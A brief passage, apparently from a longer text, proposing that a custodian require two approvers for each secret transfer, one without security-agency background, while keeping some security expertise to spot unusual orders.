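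The custodian could require two people to approve each secret transfer, at least one of whom has never worked for a security agency or its contractors. Excluding everyone with a security background would probably go too far, because the custodian needs people who can recognise an unusual order.
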